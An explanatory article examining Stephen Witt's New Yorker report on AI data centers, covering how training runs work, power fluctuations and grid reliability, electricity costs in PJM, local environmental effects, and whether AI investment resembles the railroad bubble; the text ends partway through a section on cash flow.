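# Stephen Witt's New Yorker Report on AI Data Centers

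## What Witt reported and how a data center trains an AI model

The New Yorker printed Stephen Witt's *Information Overload* in its November 3, 2025 issue and also published it under the title "Inside the Data Centers That Train A.I. and Drain the Electrical Grid." Data centers are buildings full of networked computers, with the power and cooling the machines need. Companies have run them for decades to store email and serve web pages, but the newer ones in Witt's article are built to train and run AI models. Witt visited a hall near Las Vegas that belongs to CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, and a Microsoft campus whose location he agreed to keep secret.

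Witt is an American business journalist and the author of *The Thinking Machine* (2025), a history of the chip designer Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said in a TechStuff podcast interview, *Will NVIDIA Save or Ruin the World?* (2025), that he looks for big movements of money that other reporters have missed, and that Nvidia's share price led him to the company.

The article begins with CoreWeave, which commodities traders started in 2017 to mine cryptocurrency. At the time, mining meant racing other computers through huge numbers of guesses. The best tool was the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once and that Nvidia had designed for video games. AI also needs many calculations done at once, so the founders could switch from mining to renting out GPUs.

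From there the article goes as far as robots in Beijing, and it makes three main arguments. Data centers use so much electricity that they affect the grid and its other customers. Investment in them has grown so large that the American economy and stock market now depend on it. And the whole effort depends on the belief that more chips will keep producing better AI, which, as Witt told TechStuff, no law of physics guarantees. If that belief is wrong, much of the new generating capacity and investment will have lost its purpose.

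### Inside the two sites

NextDraft's *Center Stage*, a newsletter item about the article, quotes Witt's description of arriving at a warehouse behind a thick fence and security cameras. A guard with a bulletproof vest and a holstered Taser met him past the turnstile. Witt gave up his phone and took a pair of earplugs. He told TechStuff that the CoreWeave hall was so loud he could not hear himself think, and that people who work in such places for long wear ear protectors over their earplugs.

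He talked there with people who assemble and run the machines, and the interview includes some of their stories. A CoreWeave founder wanted to hire people who could endure a lot of pain. When one crew lacked a forty-dollar component, the company hired a private jet to bring it from Seattle the same day. A Microsoft technician spent New Year's Eve setting up a shipment of chips so that customers could use them in the morning. The hurry makes commercial sense because the chips are expensive and bring in no revenue until they are running.

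Microsoft let Witt visit the campus on condition that he take no photographs and not reveal its location. It stood in farming country, behind three vehicle checkpoints. After nondisclosure agreements and a slide presentation, he entered what he calls a giant concrete barn, with rows of identical equipment, pipes for water and air, and banks of batteries. He also talked his way into the control room, which was not part of the tour.

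### From random numbers to a working model

A language model is a long list of numbers, its weights, plus a fixed recipe for combining them with whatever text comes in. Training means adjusting the weights by having the model make predictions on data and correcting its errors. A run goes like this:

1. Software fills the list with random numbers. At this stage the model produces gibberish.
2. Each GPU takes its own small share of the training data, cut into tokens (small units of text, often parts of words), and passes it through the weights. The result is a probability for every token that might come next.
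3. The software compares that prediction with the token that really came next. A common measure of the error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. At *p* = 0.01 the error is about 4.6, and at *p* = 0.5 it is about 0.7.
4. Working backward from the error, each GPU calculates how much the error would change if each weight rose slightly. This figure is the weight's gradient, *g*.
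5. The GPUs pool their gradients, and every weight *w* takes a small step in the direction that shrinks the error. In the simplest version the new weight is *w* − *ηg*, where *η* sets the size of the step.
6. The GPUs move on to the next batch of data and repeat from step 2.

Nearly all the arithmetic in steps 2 and 4 is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies a grid of weights by a list of numbers and adds up the products. Thousands of these sums are independent, so a GPU can compute them at the same time. The loop repeats for weeks or months, and Witt puts the total at ten trillion trillion calculations.

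This loop is only the first part of what developers now call training. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which describes the company's data center near Atlanta, lists other work that follows or feeds this stage, including fine-tuning on selected examples, reinforcement learning (in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well), and producing artificial training data. A single training job can also run across multiple sites, as in the network that Microsoft describes in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

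When training ends, the developer freezes the weights and copies them to other machines, which use them to answer people's requests. This process, called inference, needs only the forward calculation of step 2, repeated for each new token of the answer.

### A small file in a large building

Each pass through the training loop overwrites the same list of numbers, so a long run does not produce a bigger file than a short one. Witt guessed in the TechStuff interview that a leading model has about a trillion weights and would fit on a drive the size of a candy bar. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a trillion weights take up two terabytes. That would fit on one of the 3.84-terabyte drives Lenovo lists for its version of the Nvidia equipment Witt describes.

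So a thief who stole that file would have the product of the entire run without paying for it. The thief would still need hardware to use the file, though far less than the developer needed to make it. Microsoft says one cabinet of GPUs has more than 14 terabytes of shared memory, so a single cabinet could hold a model of that size. Witt says operators worry less about petty thieves than about spies working for a state, possibly China, which is why they keep quiet about the locations and make the buildings look dull.

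The risk of theft is a good explanation for the guards and checkpoints but a weaker one for the hidden addresses. A two-terabyte file can also be stolen over a network, and an unmarked building doesn't prevent that. Microsoft published an aerial photograph of its Atlanta site nine days after the date on Witt's issue, and Witt concedes that some of the new campuses are too big to hide.

### What one rack uses

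Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses electricity. Energy, measured in watt-hours, is the amount it uses over time. A heater that draws 1,000 watts for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour.

Witt measures data centers in racks, which are cabinet-sized blocks of computing equipment. The rack he describes, Nvidia's GB300, holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four, and he writes that it uses as much electricity as more than a hundred homes. Lenovo rates its version at 135 kilowatts, with peaks up to 155. GIGABYTE, another manufacturer, lists up to 140 kilowatts in *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, and Microsoft puts its Atlanta racks at about 140.

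A rack drawing 140 kilowatts for all 8,760 hours of a year uses about 1.23 million kilowatt-hours. The average American household used 865 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, or 10,380 over the year, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Residential electric bills in Hawaii and Connecticut* (2025). The rack therefore uses as much electricity as about 118 homes, and Witt's claim holds. This assumes the rack is busy, since the count would fall below a hundred if average power dropped below roughly 85 percent of the rating. Including the cooling plant outside the rack would raise the count.

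Companies measure the largest projects in gigawatts, or billions of watts. At the same rating, one gigawatt would run about 7,000 of these racks, with half a million GPUs in them, if none of the power went to cooling.

### The pulses in the control room

Witt watched the power repeatedly rise and fall on the control-room screen at Microsoft. He told TechStuff that it rose when the chips all did matrix multiplications together and fell when they wrote the results to file.

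The first half of that is right, but engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia give a different main cause for the regular dips in power. Their paper, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), traces them to step 5 of the loop, where the GPUs pool their gradients. A GPU draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and can fall close to idle while it exchanges results with the others. None of them can start the next batch until all have finished, so power draw falls across tens of thousands of chips at once. Writing to storage also causes dips. Operators periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, in case hardware fails, but they do this much less often than the GPUs synchronize.

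Witt does not say how far apart the pulses were, so he may have seen some checkpoints. But he also says that the model got a little smarter with every pulse, which fits synchronization better, because the weights change once per pass through the loop, whereas a checkpoint only copies them. The slip is small for a podcast explanation, but it matters because synchronization is built into the training method, so an operator could not get rid of the dips by saving files less often. Engineers can overlap some of the communication with calculation or let GPUs run out of step, but Choukse and colleagues note that the second option reduces accuracy.

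Inference does not produce similar patterns, according to *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), a briefing from the data center advisory group Uptime Institute. This is probably because users' requests arrive at different times and no single loop synchronizes all the chips.

Utilities care about the swings because they are large and fast. Choukse and colleagues put them at tens or hundreds of megawatts for the largest jobs. A dip can come every second or every few tens of seconds, while power stations, according to Nvidia, take between one and ninety minutes to respond to a jump in demand. Neighboring customers may notice flickering lights.

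Resonance is the more serious worry. Parts of a power system have natural rhythms at which small, regular pushes build up, as they do on a child's swing. In the run that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the fluctuation lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. That range overlaps with the frequencies at which long transmission lines resonate, below about 1 cycle per second, and those at which neighboring generators do, roughly 1 to 2.5. The researchers also warn of damage to turbine shafts, but by their figures shafts resonate from about 7 cycles per second upward. That danger therefore looks less immediate for this run, although the rhythm shifts as training methods change.

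In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida set off grid oscillations that ended only when operators took it out of service. The unit drove the oscillations with about 200 megawatts and caused no serious disruption. The engineers worry that a large training job could drive oscillations with more power.

When several training jobs share a site, their power swings partly cancel if their rhythms are unrelated, so the total swing grows with the square root of the number of jobs. It grows in proportion to the number of jobs if they fall into step. Sixteen jobs that each swing by 5 megawatts would typically add up to about 20 megawatts in the first case and 80 in the second. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) examines one way jobs could fall into step. A shared power limit slows them down only while they are calculating, which could gradually pull them into a common rhythm.

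Operators have three main remedies, and Microsoft says it has developed all of them with partners. Software can give the GPUs filler work during the dips, the GPUs can enforce a minimum power level themselves, or batteries and similar devices can charge during the dips and discharge during the peaks. The first two usually smooth demand by wasting electricity. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90 percent of a GPU's rated power, energy use rose by 10.5 percent. Even then, a 100-megawatt job could not have met a utility's limit of 10 megawatts on rapid swings. Storage wastes much less electricity but costs more, so Choukse and colleagues recommend combining it with the GPU controls.

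Nvidia has since added energy storage to the power supply of its GB300 rack, which it says can cut peak grid demand by up to 30 percent. Santiago Grijalva, an electrical engineer at Georgia Tech, told the trade publication Utility Dive that the change was "a moderate big deal," limited to Nvidia's high-end systems.

In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, issued an alert about large computing loads at its highest level. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) cites significant oscillations and sudden drops in demand, which develop within seconds and leave operators little or no time to react. The drops are a separate problem from the training pulses. Cuthrell's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (2026) reports that in some of them, more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load left the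 grid in seconds. This unbalances the system about as much as losing a large power station. The alert told grid companies to report by August 3 how they model and protect against such loads. *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the alert is not itself a binding standard. NERC planned to write standards by the end of 2026, and they could take effect in 2027 if federal energy regulators approve them, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

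## Electricity demand and who pays for it

Witt's argument about electricity has four premises:

1. A single data center can now draw as much power as a city.
2. Power companies cannot add supply as fast as demand grows.
3. Other customers pay part of the cost.
4. For the next several years, most of the new supply will burn fossil fuel.

The first claim is true of a handful of sites. The other three are better supported for the mid-Atlantic states, where data centers are densest, than for the country as a whole.

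### Cities and gigawatts

Bryan Hanson, an executive at the power company Constellation, made the comparison with Philadelphia, putting the city's load at about one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, which xAI built in Memphis, follows at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Another Epoch AI listing puts Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts. In both listings, at least one site has reached a gigawatt for computing equipment alone, even without counting cooling.

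The data center figures are capacities, but the 800 megawatts that Epoch AI gives for San Diego, as a point of comparison, is an average over the year. A fair comparison would use the data center's average too, which is somewhat lower than its maximum.

The same distinction matters more for the figure Witt takes from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who has said that the United States needs another 92 gigawatts for AI. The best official estimate to compare it with is in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The report starts from shipments of servers and chips, multiplies by the power each machine draws, and adds cooling. It estimates that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity, and projects 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8 percent, for 2030.

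Averaged over the year, that is a rise from about 22 gigawatts to 74. The increase of 52 gigawatts is well short of Schmidt's 92, and even the laboratory's most extreme case for 2030 implies an increase of only about 74. But operators request much larger grid connections than their data centers use on average, because they keep spare equipment and plan for peaks. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use half of the capacity requested, and estimate that they will need 148 gigawatts of connections in 2030, about 104 more than in 2024. Schmidt's number is therefore a reasonable estimate of the growth in grid connections, but too high for the growth in electricity use.

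The forecast ranges from 521 to 843 terawatt-hours and does not model shortages of grid power that might stop some of the machines from running. Under the forecast, data centers account for only a third of the growth in American electricity use up to 2030.

### The term paper

Witt says that having an AI model write a 5,000-token term paper takes about as much electricity as running a microwave oven for three minutes. For a 1,000-watt oven, that is 50 watt-hours, or 0.01 watt-hours per token.

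Published figures for ordinary prompts are far lower. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to the Gemini app, including cooling and idle machines. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query. Joshua You's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimated 0.3 watt-hours for a 500-token reply.

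Most of these numbers cannot be converted to energy per token, because the companies do not say how long the replies were. You's figure works out to 0.0006 watt-hours per token, so a term paper would take 3 watt-hours, which a microwave uses in eleven seconds. Witt's 50 watt-hours is about 170 times You's figure for a prompt. The paper's length accounts for a factor of ten, but not for the remaining factor of about 17.

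Several things could explain that gap. Bigger models do more arithmetic for each token. A chip that answers many users at once spreads the energy used to read the model's weights across all of them, so a half-empty chip uses more energy per token. Reasoning models also write long passages of working that the user may never see, so a 5,000-token paper can require many times that number of tokens. Witt's figure is believable for a large model that reasons at length, but it was too high for everyday use in late 2025.

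At least one published estimate is higher than Witt's. In an article by Leffer, the computer scientist Shaolei Ren says that writing one email with ChatGPT can use as much energy as driving an electric car half a mile. At a typical 0.3 kilowatt-hours per mile, that is 150 watt-hours, three times Witt's figure, even though an email is much shorter than the text his figure covers.

None of this changes the national total, which researchers calculate from the machines rather than the prompts. Prompts that each use little electricity can still add up to a very large load if people and software send enough of them.

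### Five minutes and fifteen seconds

Data center operators aim to be available 99.999 percent of the time, which allows five minutes and fifteen seconds of downtime a year. An outage cuts off customers, can set a training run back to its last saved copy, and leaves expensive chips idle. Developers therefore want power that runs day and night, and look to nuclear and gas plants to supply it.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, implies that a data center can stay up without drawing full power from the grid at every moment. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of their equipment stands partly idle the rest of the time. The researchers estimated how much constant new load each of 22 regions, covering most of the country, could take without exceeding its past peaks if the new customers cut back when demand was highest.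 They found room for 76 gigawatts in total, provided that the new load gave up 0.25 percent of its maximum yearly consumption.

That 0.25 percent equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, about 250 times the downtime operators allow themselves. In practice, operators would make partial cuts over more hours and cover them with batteries or generators, or by postponing work. Training is easier to postpone than answering users' questions. The study is a first estimate and leaves out bottlenecks in the transmission network, so the spare capacity may not be where developers want to build. Still, it considerably weakens the second premise, because part of the shortage comes from the terms on which operators request power for data centers.

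PJM, which runs the grid in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia, faces a shortage of generating capacity under current conditions. It holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to making capacity available in a future year. Utility Dive reports that the auction for 2026/27 fell about 210 megawatts short of the reserve target and the one for 2027/28 about 6,520 megawatts short. New Jersey's utility regulator expects the shortage to worsen. Its report, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), cites a PJM forecast that summer peak demand will grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, and finds that obstacles outside the market are holding back new plants. Actual consumption has grown more slowly so far, with PJM's load in the first half of 2026 up 2.5 percent from a year earlier.

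### Two power plants in Pennsylvania

Constellation is restarting Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which it closed in 2019, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the output for 20 years. (The 1979 accident was in Unit 2.) Constellation has renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center. In September 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its environmental review and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation's exemption request and three license amendments were still pending. Constellation says the work is ahead of schedule and the reactor will return in 2027.

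For a while the grid connection looked like a bigger obstacle than the reactor. Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart* (2026) describes a PJM analysis suggesting that the plant might have to wait until 2031. Constellation disagreed, and World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that by June the company had federal approval to transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights from another of its plants. If all goes well, the existing reactor will bring back 835 megawatts about three years after the announcement, which is less than the New Carlisle site can draw.

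Homer City, in the west of the state, is a much larger project. A coal plant closed there in 2023, and developers are replacing it with a gas plant of about 4.4 gigawatts, which does not yet generate power. Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Update* (2026) calls it the largest gas-fired plant under construction in the country, with more than 2,000 workers on site. Two of its seven main turbines were in place by mid-November, according to WPXI's *Homer City Energy Campus installs first equipment* (2026).

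Marcellus Drilling News' *Amazon Files Plans for 36 Data Centers at Homer City Gas Plant* (2026) reports that Amazon has filed a plan for 36 data centers on about 1,100 acres of the campus. The county's review runs until January 12, 2027, and opponents are contesting the air permit. Their fact sheet, Concerned Residents of Western PA's *What Is Happening in Homer City?* (2026), puts greenhouse gas emissions at 10.5 million tons a year and cites a model estimate of 13 to 22 premature deaths a year from the plant's air pollution. Both figures come from an analysis by Earthjustice and the Better Data Center Project, which campaign against such plants, though the analysis used the Environmental Protection Agency's health model.

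Homer City's gas project is more typical of the power planned for data centers than Three Mile Island's nuclear one. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity that would serve data centers directly, and estimates that renewables will supply less than 20 percent of the energy from such projects by 2032. The planned gas capacity exceeds all the grid connections that Berkeley Lab expects data centers to need in 2030, so developers will probably never build much of it, and many may struggle to finance their proposals. Even so, E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* also forecasts that gas will dominate new generation for AI in the near term. By comparison, the deals that Google and Amazon signed with Constellation in the fall of 2026 support almost 1.1 gigawatts of nuclear expansions (Walton, 2026, *Constellation,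 Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*).

According to the Energy Information Administration, solar panels and batteries made up about four fifths of the capacity that American developers planned to add in 2025. A data center that buys from the grid uses some of that capacity, but at night it also keeps older plants running. Leffer writes that PJM plans to keep coal plants in West Virginia and Maryland open past their retirement dates to supply data centers. The fourth premise is therefore right about the plants that data center developers build for themselves, and about PJM, where solar and wind produced only about 8 percent of the power in the first half of 2026. It is less certain for places that are adding a lot of solar, such as Texas.

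### Rate requests, wholesale prices and bills

Witt gives two figures on cost, and neither measures what data centers have added to household bills.

The first figure, about $30 billion in rate increases that utilities sought, almost certainly comes from PowerLines, a consumer group that counted $29 billion in requests and approvals for the first half of 2025. That total covers both gas and electric utilities, and it includes rate increases sought for any reason, such as old power lines, storm damage and wildfire protection. Regulators often grant less than a utility asks for.

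The second figure is a 200 percent rise in wholesale prices. Bloomberg's *AI Data Centers Are Sending Power Bills Soaring* (2025) compared prices at thousands of points on the grid and found increases of up to 267 percent over five years in areas near data centers. That is the maximum, not the average. The increases are also measured from 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand and natural gas was unusually cheap.

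Wholesale prices, which utilities pay for power in bulk, are only part of a household's bill. The retail price also covers local wires, meters, administration and public programs, and regulators usually change it slowly. If wholesale power makes up 40 percent of a bill and its price triples while other charges stay the same, the bill rises by 80 percent.

Better evidence comes from PJM's independent market monitor, a firm called Monitoring Analytics. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) breaks the wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour down as follows:

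| Dollars per megawatt-hour | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 49.21 | 72.68 | 23.47 |
| Capacity | 6.39 | 19.61 | 13.22 |
| Transmission | 18.82 | 19.88 | 1.06 |
| Other | 1.73 | 2.32 | 0.59 |
| Total | 76.16 | 114.50 | 38.34 |

Capacity is the payment plants receive for promising to be available. Every plant that clears the auction receives the same price, so when extra demand raises that price, all customers pay more for all the capacity, including what they would have needed anyway. The monitor estimates how the auctions would have turned out without data centers, and on that basis attributes to data centers $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the charges over the last four auctions, and $11.11 of the $114.50 in the table.

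The $11.11 per megawatt-hour would cost a household using the national average of 865 kilowatt-hours a month about $9.60 a month if the utility passed all of it on. It accounts for less than a third of the rise in wholesale prices, while energy accounts for most of it. January alone, at $191 per megawatt-hour, pulled up the half-year average.

The estimate could be too low because it leaves out whatever data centers add to the price of energy and transmission (Utility Dive, 2026). It could also be too high in the longer run because it assumes that power plants would have offered the same capacity without the data centers.

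Data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost in the December 2025 auction, and Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of this was for data centers not yet built. Customers will pay for that capacity whether or not the buildings open. Joseph Bowring, who heads the monitoring firm, wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction, so that their demand no longer sets the price for everyone else. Ohio has tried another remedy at the local utility level, requiring AEP Ohio's large new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less.

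Evidence on the other side comes from *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (2025), by a team at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle led by Ryan Wiser. The paper compares states between 2019 and 2024 and finds that, after inflation, retail prices tended to rise less or fall more where demand grew most. The reason is that much of a utility's cost is fixed, so new demand can spread it over more kilowatt-hours. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which comes to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another billion. If serving it requires $50 million a year in new equipment, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to about 9.5 cents. If it requires $200 million, the cost rises to 10.9 cents. The break-even point is $100 million, or 10 cents for each new kilowatt-hour.

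The two findings are consistent. Wiser's data end in 2024, when many utilities still had spare capacity, and PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. New load lowers bills while there is spare capacity and raises them once the region has to compete for scarce power plants. The third premise is right for PJM now, but that doesn't make it right for earlier years or for every other state.

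### Water, soil and turbines

An alfalfa farmer in Witt's article says data centers use little water, as does Witt, and also talks about electricity rates and topsoil. The farmer is mostly right about water. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023. That would irrigate about 11,000 to 13,000 acres of alfalfa in a dry western state, where the crop needs four or five feet of water a year. American farmers harvest millions of acres of alfalfa. Newer data centers can use even less water. Microsoft says its Atlanta data center recirculates its cooling water and rarely has to replace it.

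According to opponents' figures, the Homer City gas plant could lose up to 27 million gallons of water a day to evaporation. If it did so all year, it would consume almost 10 billion gallons, more than half of what all the country's data centers used directly in 2023. That is a maximum for a plant that is not running yet, but it shows why an estimate that counts only the water used on site at data centers can mislead. A national total is also a poor guide to the effects on a town that relies on one small river or aquifer.

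The loss of farmland gets less attention. Homer City's developers are building on an old industrial site, whereas the Microsoft campus that Witt visited is in farming country. The acreage is tiny nationally, but it can be the only issue that matters to a farmer who rents the field next door, because nobody farms land again once it is under concrete.

Air pollution in Memphis is the best-documented local harm. To open its first Colossus site quickly, xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without air permits, arguing that temporary equipment did not need any. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35. Such turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The Atlantic's *Inside the Dirty, Dystopian World of AI Data Centers* (2026) follows local campaigner KeShaun Pearson through southwest Memphis, where residents already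 lived among heavy industry. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. Air tests commissioned by the city had found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but the tests did not include ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

The company has since moved toward permanent generation. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reports that it is building its own 1.2-gigawatt power plant. Generating its own power spares other customers some of the cost of serving the company but exposes neighbors to the exhaust.

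### Critics and public opinion

Some writers think the public greatly overestimates the harms. The best known is Andy Masley, who argues in *The AI Water Issue Is Fake* (2025) that data centers use little water compared with farms, golf courses and other industries, and that one person's chatbot use is too small to worry about. The alfalfa comparison supports his first point, and the published figures per prompt support his second. But because he divides a harm among many users or compares it with a national total, his argument is much weaker when applied to a turbine beside a particular neighborhood, or to capacity charges, which people in PJM's territory pay whether they use AI or not.

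Public opinion has turned against data centers. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. It also cites Pew surveys in which the share calling data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 percent in January to 54 percent in the summer. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York issued an executive order on the largest data centers.

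Rising utility rates have become an issue in some elections, according to the radio program Science Friday, and opponents of data centers also fight individual projects. In mid-November 2026 the AIAIAI.FYI map showed 76 large AI sites in operation, 20 under construction and eight contested, blocked or cancelled. In New York, the company Stream plans a 500-megawatt data center near Tonawanda Seneca land. AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers* reports that the tribe and the Sierra Club are fighting it in court and that the state has not decided whether Hochul's order covers it.

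## Capital spending and the question of a bubble

Lawsuits and power shortages can delay individual sites, but the pace of the whole build-out depends on how long companies and lenders keep funding it. Witt gives reasons for and against expecting a crash, and most can now be checked against another year of results.

### What would make it a bubble

A bubble, in the usual economic sense, is a period when buyers pay much more for an asset than its future income can justify. Economists measure what that income is worth now by its present value:

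*V* = *C*₁/(1 + *r*) + *C*₂/(1 + *r*)² + *C*₃/(1 + *r*)³ + …

Here *C*₁ is the cash the asset brings in, net of running costs, during its first year, *C*₂ is the same figure for its second year, and so on. Cash that arrives later is discounted more, at a rate *r* equal to what the investor could earn elsewhere at similar risk.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a small data center that will bring in $30 million a year for five years. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that income is worth $114 million today, so the project makes sense. If the AI works just as well but customers arrive two years late, and the equipment still earns for five years, the income is worth $94 million and the company has overpaid. If the chips also go out of date on the original schedule, only three years of income remain, worth $62 million.

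Witt makes the same distinction between the technology and the investment. He told TechStuff that the build-out is "not a boondoggle," because the technical achievement is real and would survive a financial failure. But he also said that "it can all flop" and that some companies had already wasted a lot of money on weak models. A month later, *‘The rocket ship keeps going off’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quoted Witt, who once worked for a hedge fund, on how a crash might happen. He said that so much depends on the timing of cash flows. If the data centers and Nvidia chips did not pay off at the right moment, everything might crash "for a little while," and he thought this might already be happening.

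### Witt's evidence on both sides

Witt puts data center construction at 2 to 3 percent of GDP. Railroad construction reached about 6 percent in the nineteenth century, and the panic of 1893 followed. He also worries that AI companies sell similar products and quickly copy each other's improvements, which makes it hard for any of them to charge much more than cost. Meanwhile, technology companies are running down their cash.

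Kerry Person, an industry figure in the article, doubts that there is enough money for all the projects waiting in line. A rough calculation supports this doubt. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center, including chips, at $50 billion to $60 billion. Gas plants with a total capacity of 177 gigawatts are planned for data centers. At $50 billion per gigawatt, building enough data centers to use even half of that capacity would cost about $4.4 trillion, equal to six years of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at their 2026 rate.

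Some of the announced sums also look improvised. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told President Trump that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A microphone later caught him telling Trump that he had not been sure which number to give. Meta did plan to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, but it would have to spend much more than that in each of the next two years to reach $600 billion.

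But Witt found far more demand than operators could meet, and he told TechStuff that this demand had been building up for four or five years. A Microsoft executive was afraid of building too little. That fear is reasonable for any one company, because a shortage of computing power could lose it customers for good, while a few surplus buildings would only cost it money. If every company acts on it, though, together they can build too much.

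The investment firm Blackstone, which owns the data center company QTS, is confident for a different reason. It signs fifteen-year leases with creditworthy tenants, so it collects rent whether or not AI makes money. These leases probably protect Blackstone, but they are weaker evidence that the boom as a whole is sound, because they only move the risk to the tenants, who may need about three generations of chips to keep a building useful until the lease runs out.

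### Measuring the boom against the railroads

According to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together they would spend at most about $740 billion, or 2.3 percent of an American GDP of roughly $32 trillion. Including SpaceX, which now includes xAI and plans to spend up to $88 billion, raises the share to 2.6 percent. Evercore and Bank of America expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, or about 3 percent of the same GDP.

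Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the 2026 total for the same four companies at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Their 2024 spending was therefore under 1 percent of GDP. Witt's range fits 2026 better than the year he was writing, unless he also counted many smaller builders.

These percentages depend heavily on what they include. In mid-2025 the Census Bureau put construction of data center buildings at about $40 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of GDP, so Witt's figure must include the chips and other equipment. In the month Witt's article appeared, Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs put AI investment at less than 1 percent of GDP. The four companies' totals are broader still and include foreign sites and Amazon's warehouses. The railroad figure is also uncertain, because nobody measured GDP in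 the 1880s and economists had to reconstruct it later.

Imports are a second difficulty. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when Microsoft buys a $1 million server from abroad, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for the import. Computing equipment is the largest cost in an AI data center, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, whereas American mills were making most of the country's rails by the 1880s. A dollar of AI spending therefore supports less American production than a dollar of railroad spending did, and a sudden stop would reduce GDP by less than the fall in spending. Customs figures overstate the difference, though, because much of the price of a chip can go to an American company even when the factory is abroad. Witt told TechStuff that Nvidia earns a gross margin of 70 to 80 percent on some chips.

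The comparison looks worse for AI once it takes account of how long the assets last. Companies usually assume that servers last five or six years, and some critics think two or three is more realistic for AI chips. Rails lasted much longer, and trains still use some nineteenth-century embankments and tunnels. Suppose that three fifths of the $740 billion goes on computing equipment that lasts five years and the rest on buildings and power systems that last twenty. The loss of value from wear and obsolescence is then:

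- $444 billion ÷ 5 = about $89 billion a year for the equipment
- $296 billion ÷ 20 = about $15 billion a year for everything else

That comes to $104 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of GDP. If railroad assets lasted thirty years on average, a year of construction at 6 percent of GDP lost value equal to only 0.2 percent of GDP annually. So AI is the smaller boom by the usual measure, but investors have less time to recover each year's spending. These figures depend on assumed lifetimes. If chips last only three years, the AI figure rises to about 0.5 percent.

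The Panic of 1893 is weak evidence about timing, because track-laying had peaked in 1887 and fears about the gold backing of the dollar also helped cause the crisis. But the aftermath fits well with Witt's distinction between whether a technology is useful and whether its investors make money. Many railroad investors lost their money, though the railroads were as useful as their promoters had said. By 1894 bankrupt companies owned about a quarter of the country's track, and most of their trains kept running.

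### Cash, leases and loans

Witt's worry about cash has come true. A company's free cash flow is the cash its operations bring in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that free cash flow was negative in the third quarter of 2026 for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and that only Microsoft's was still positive.

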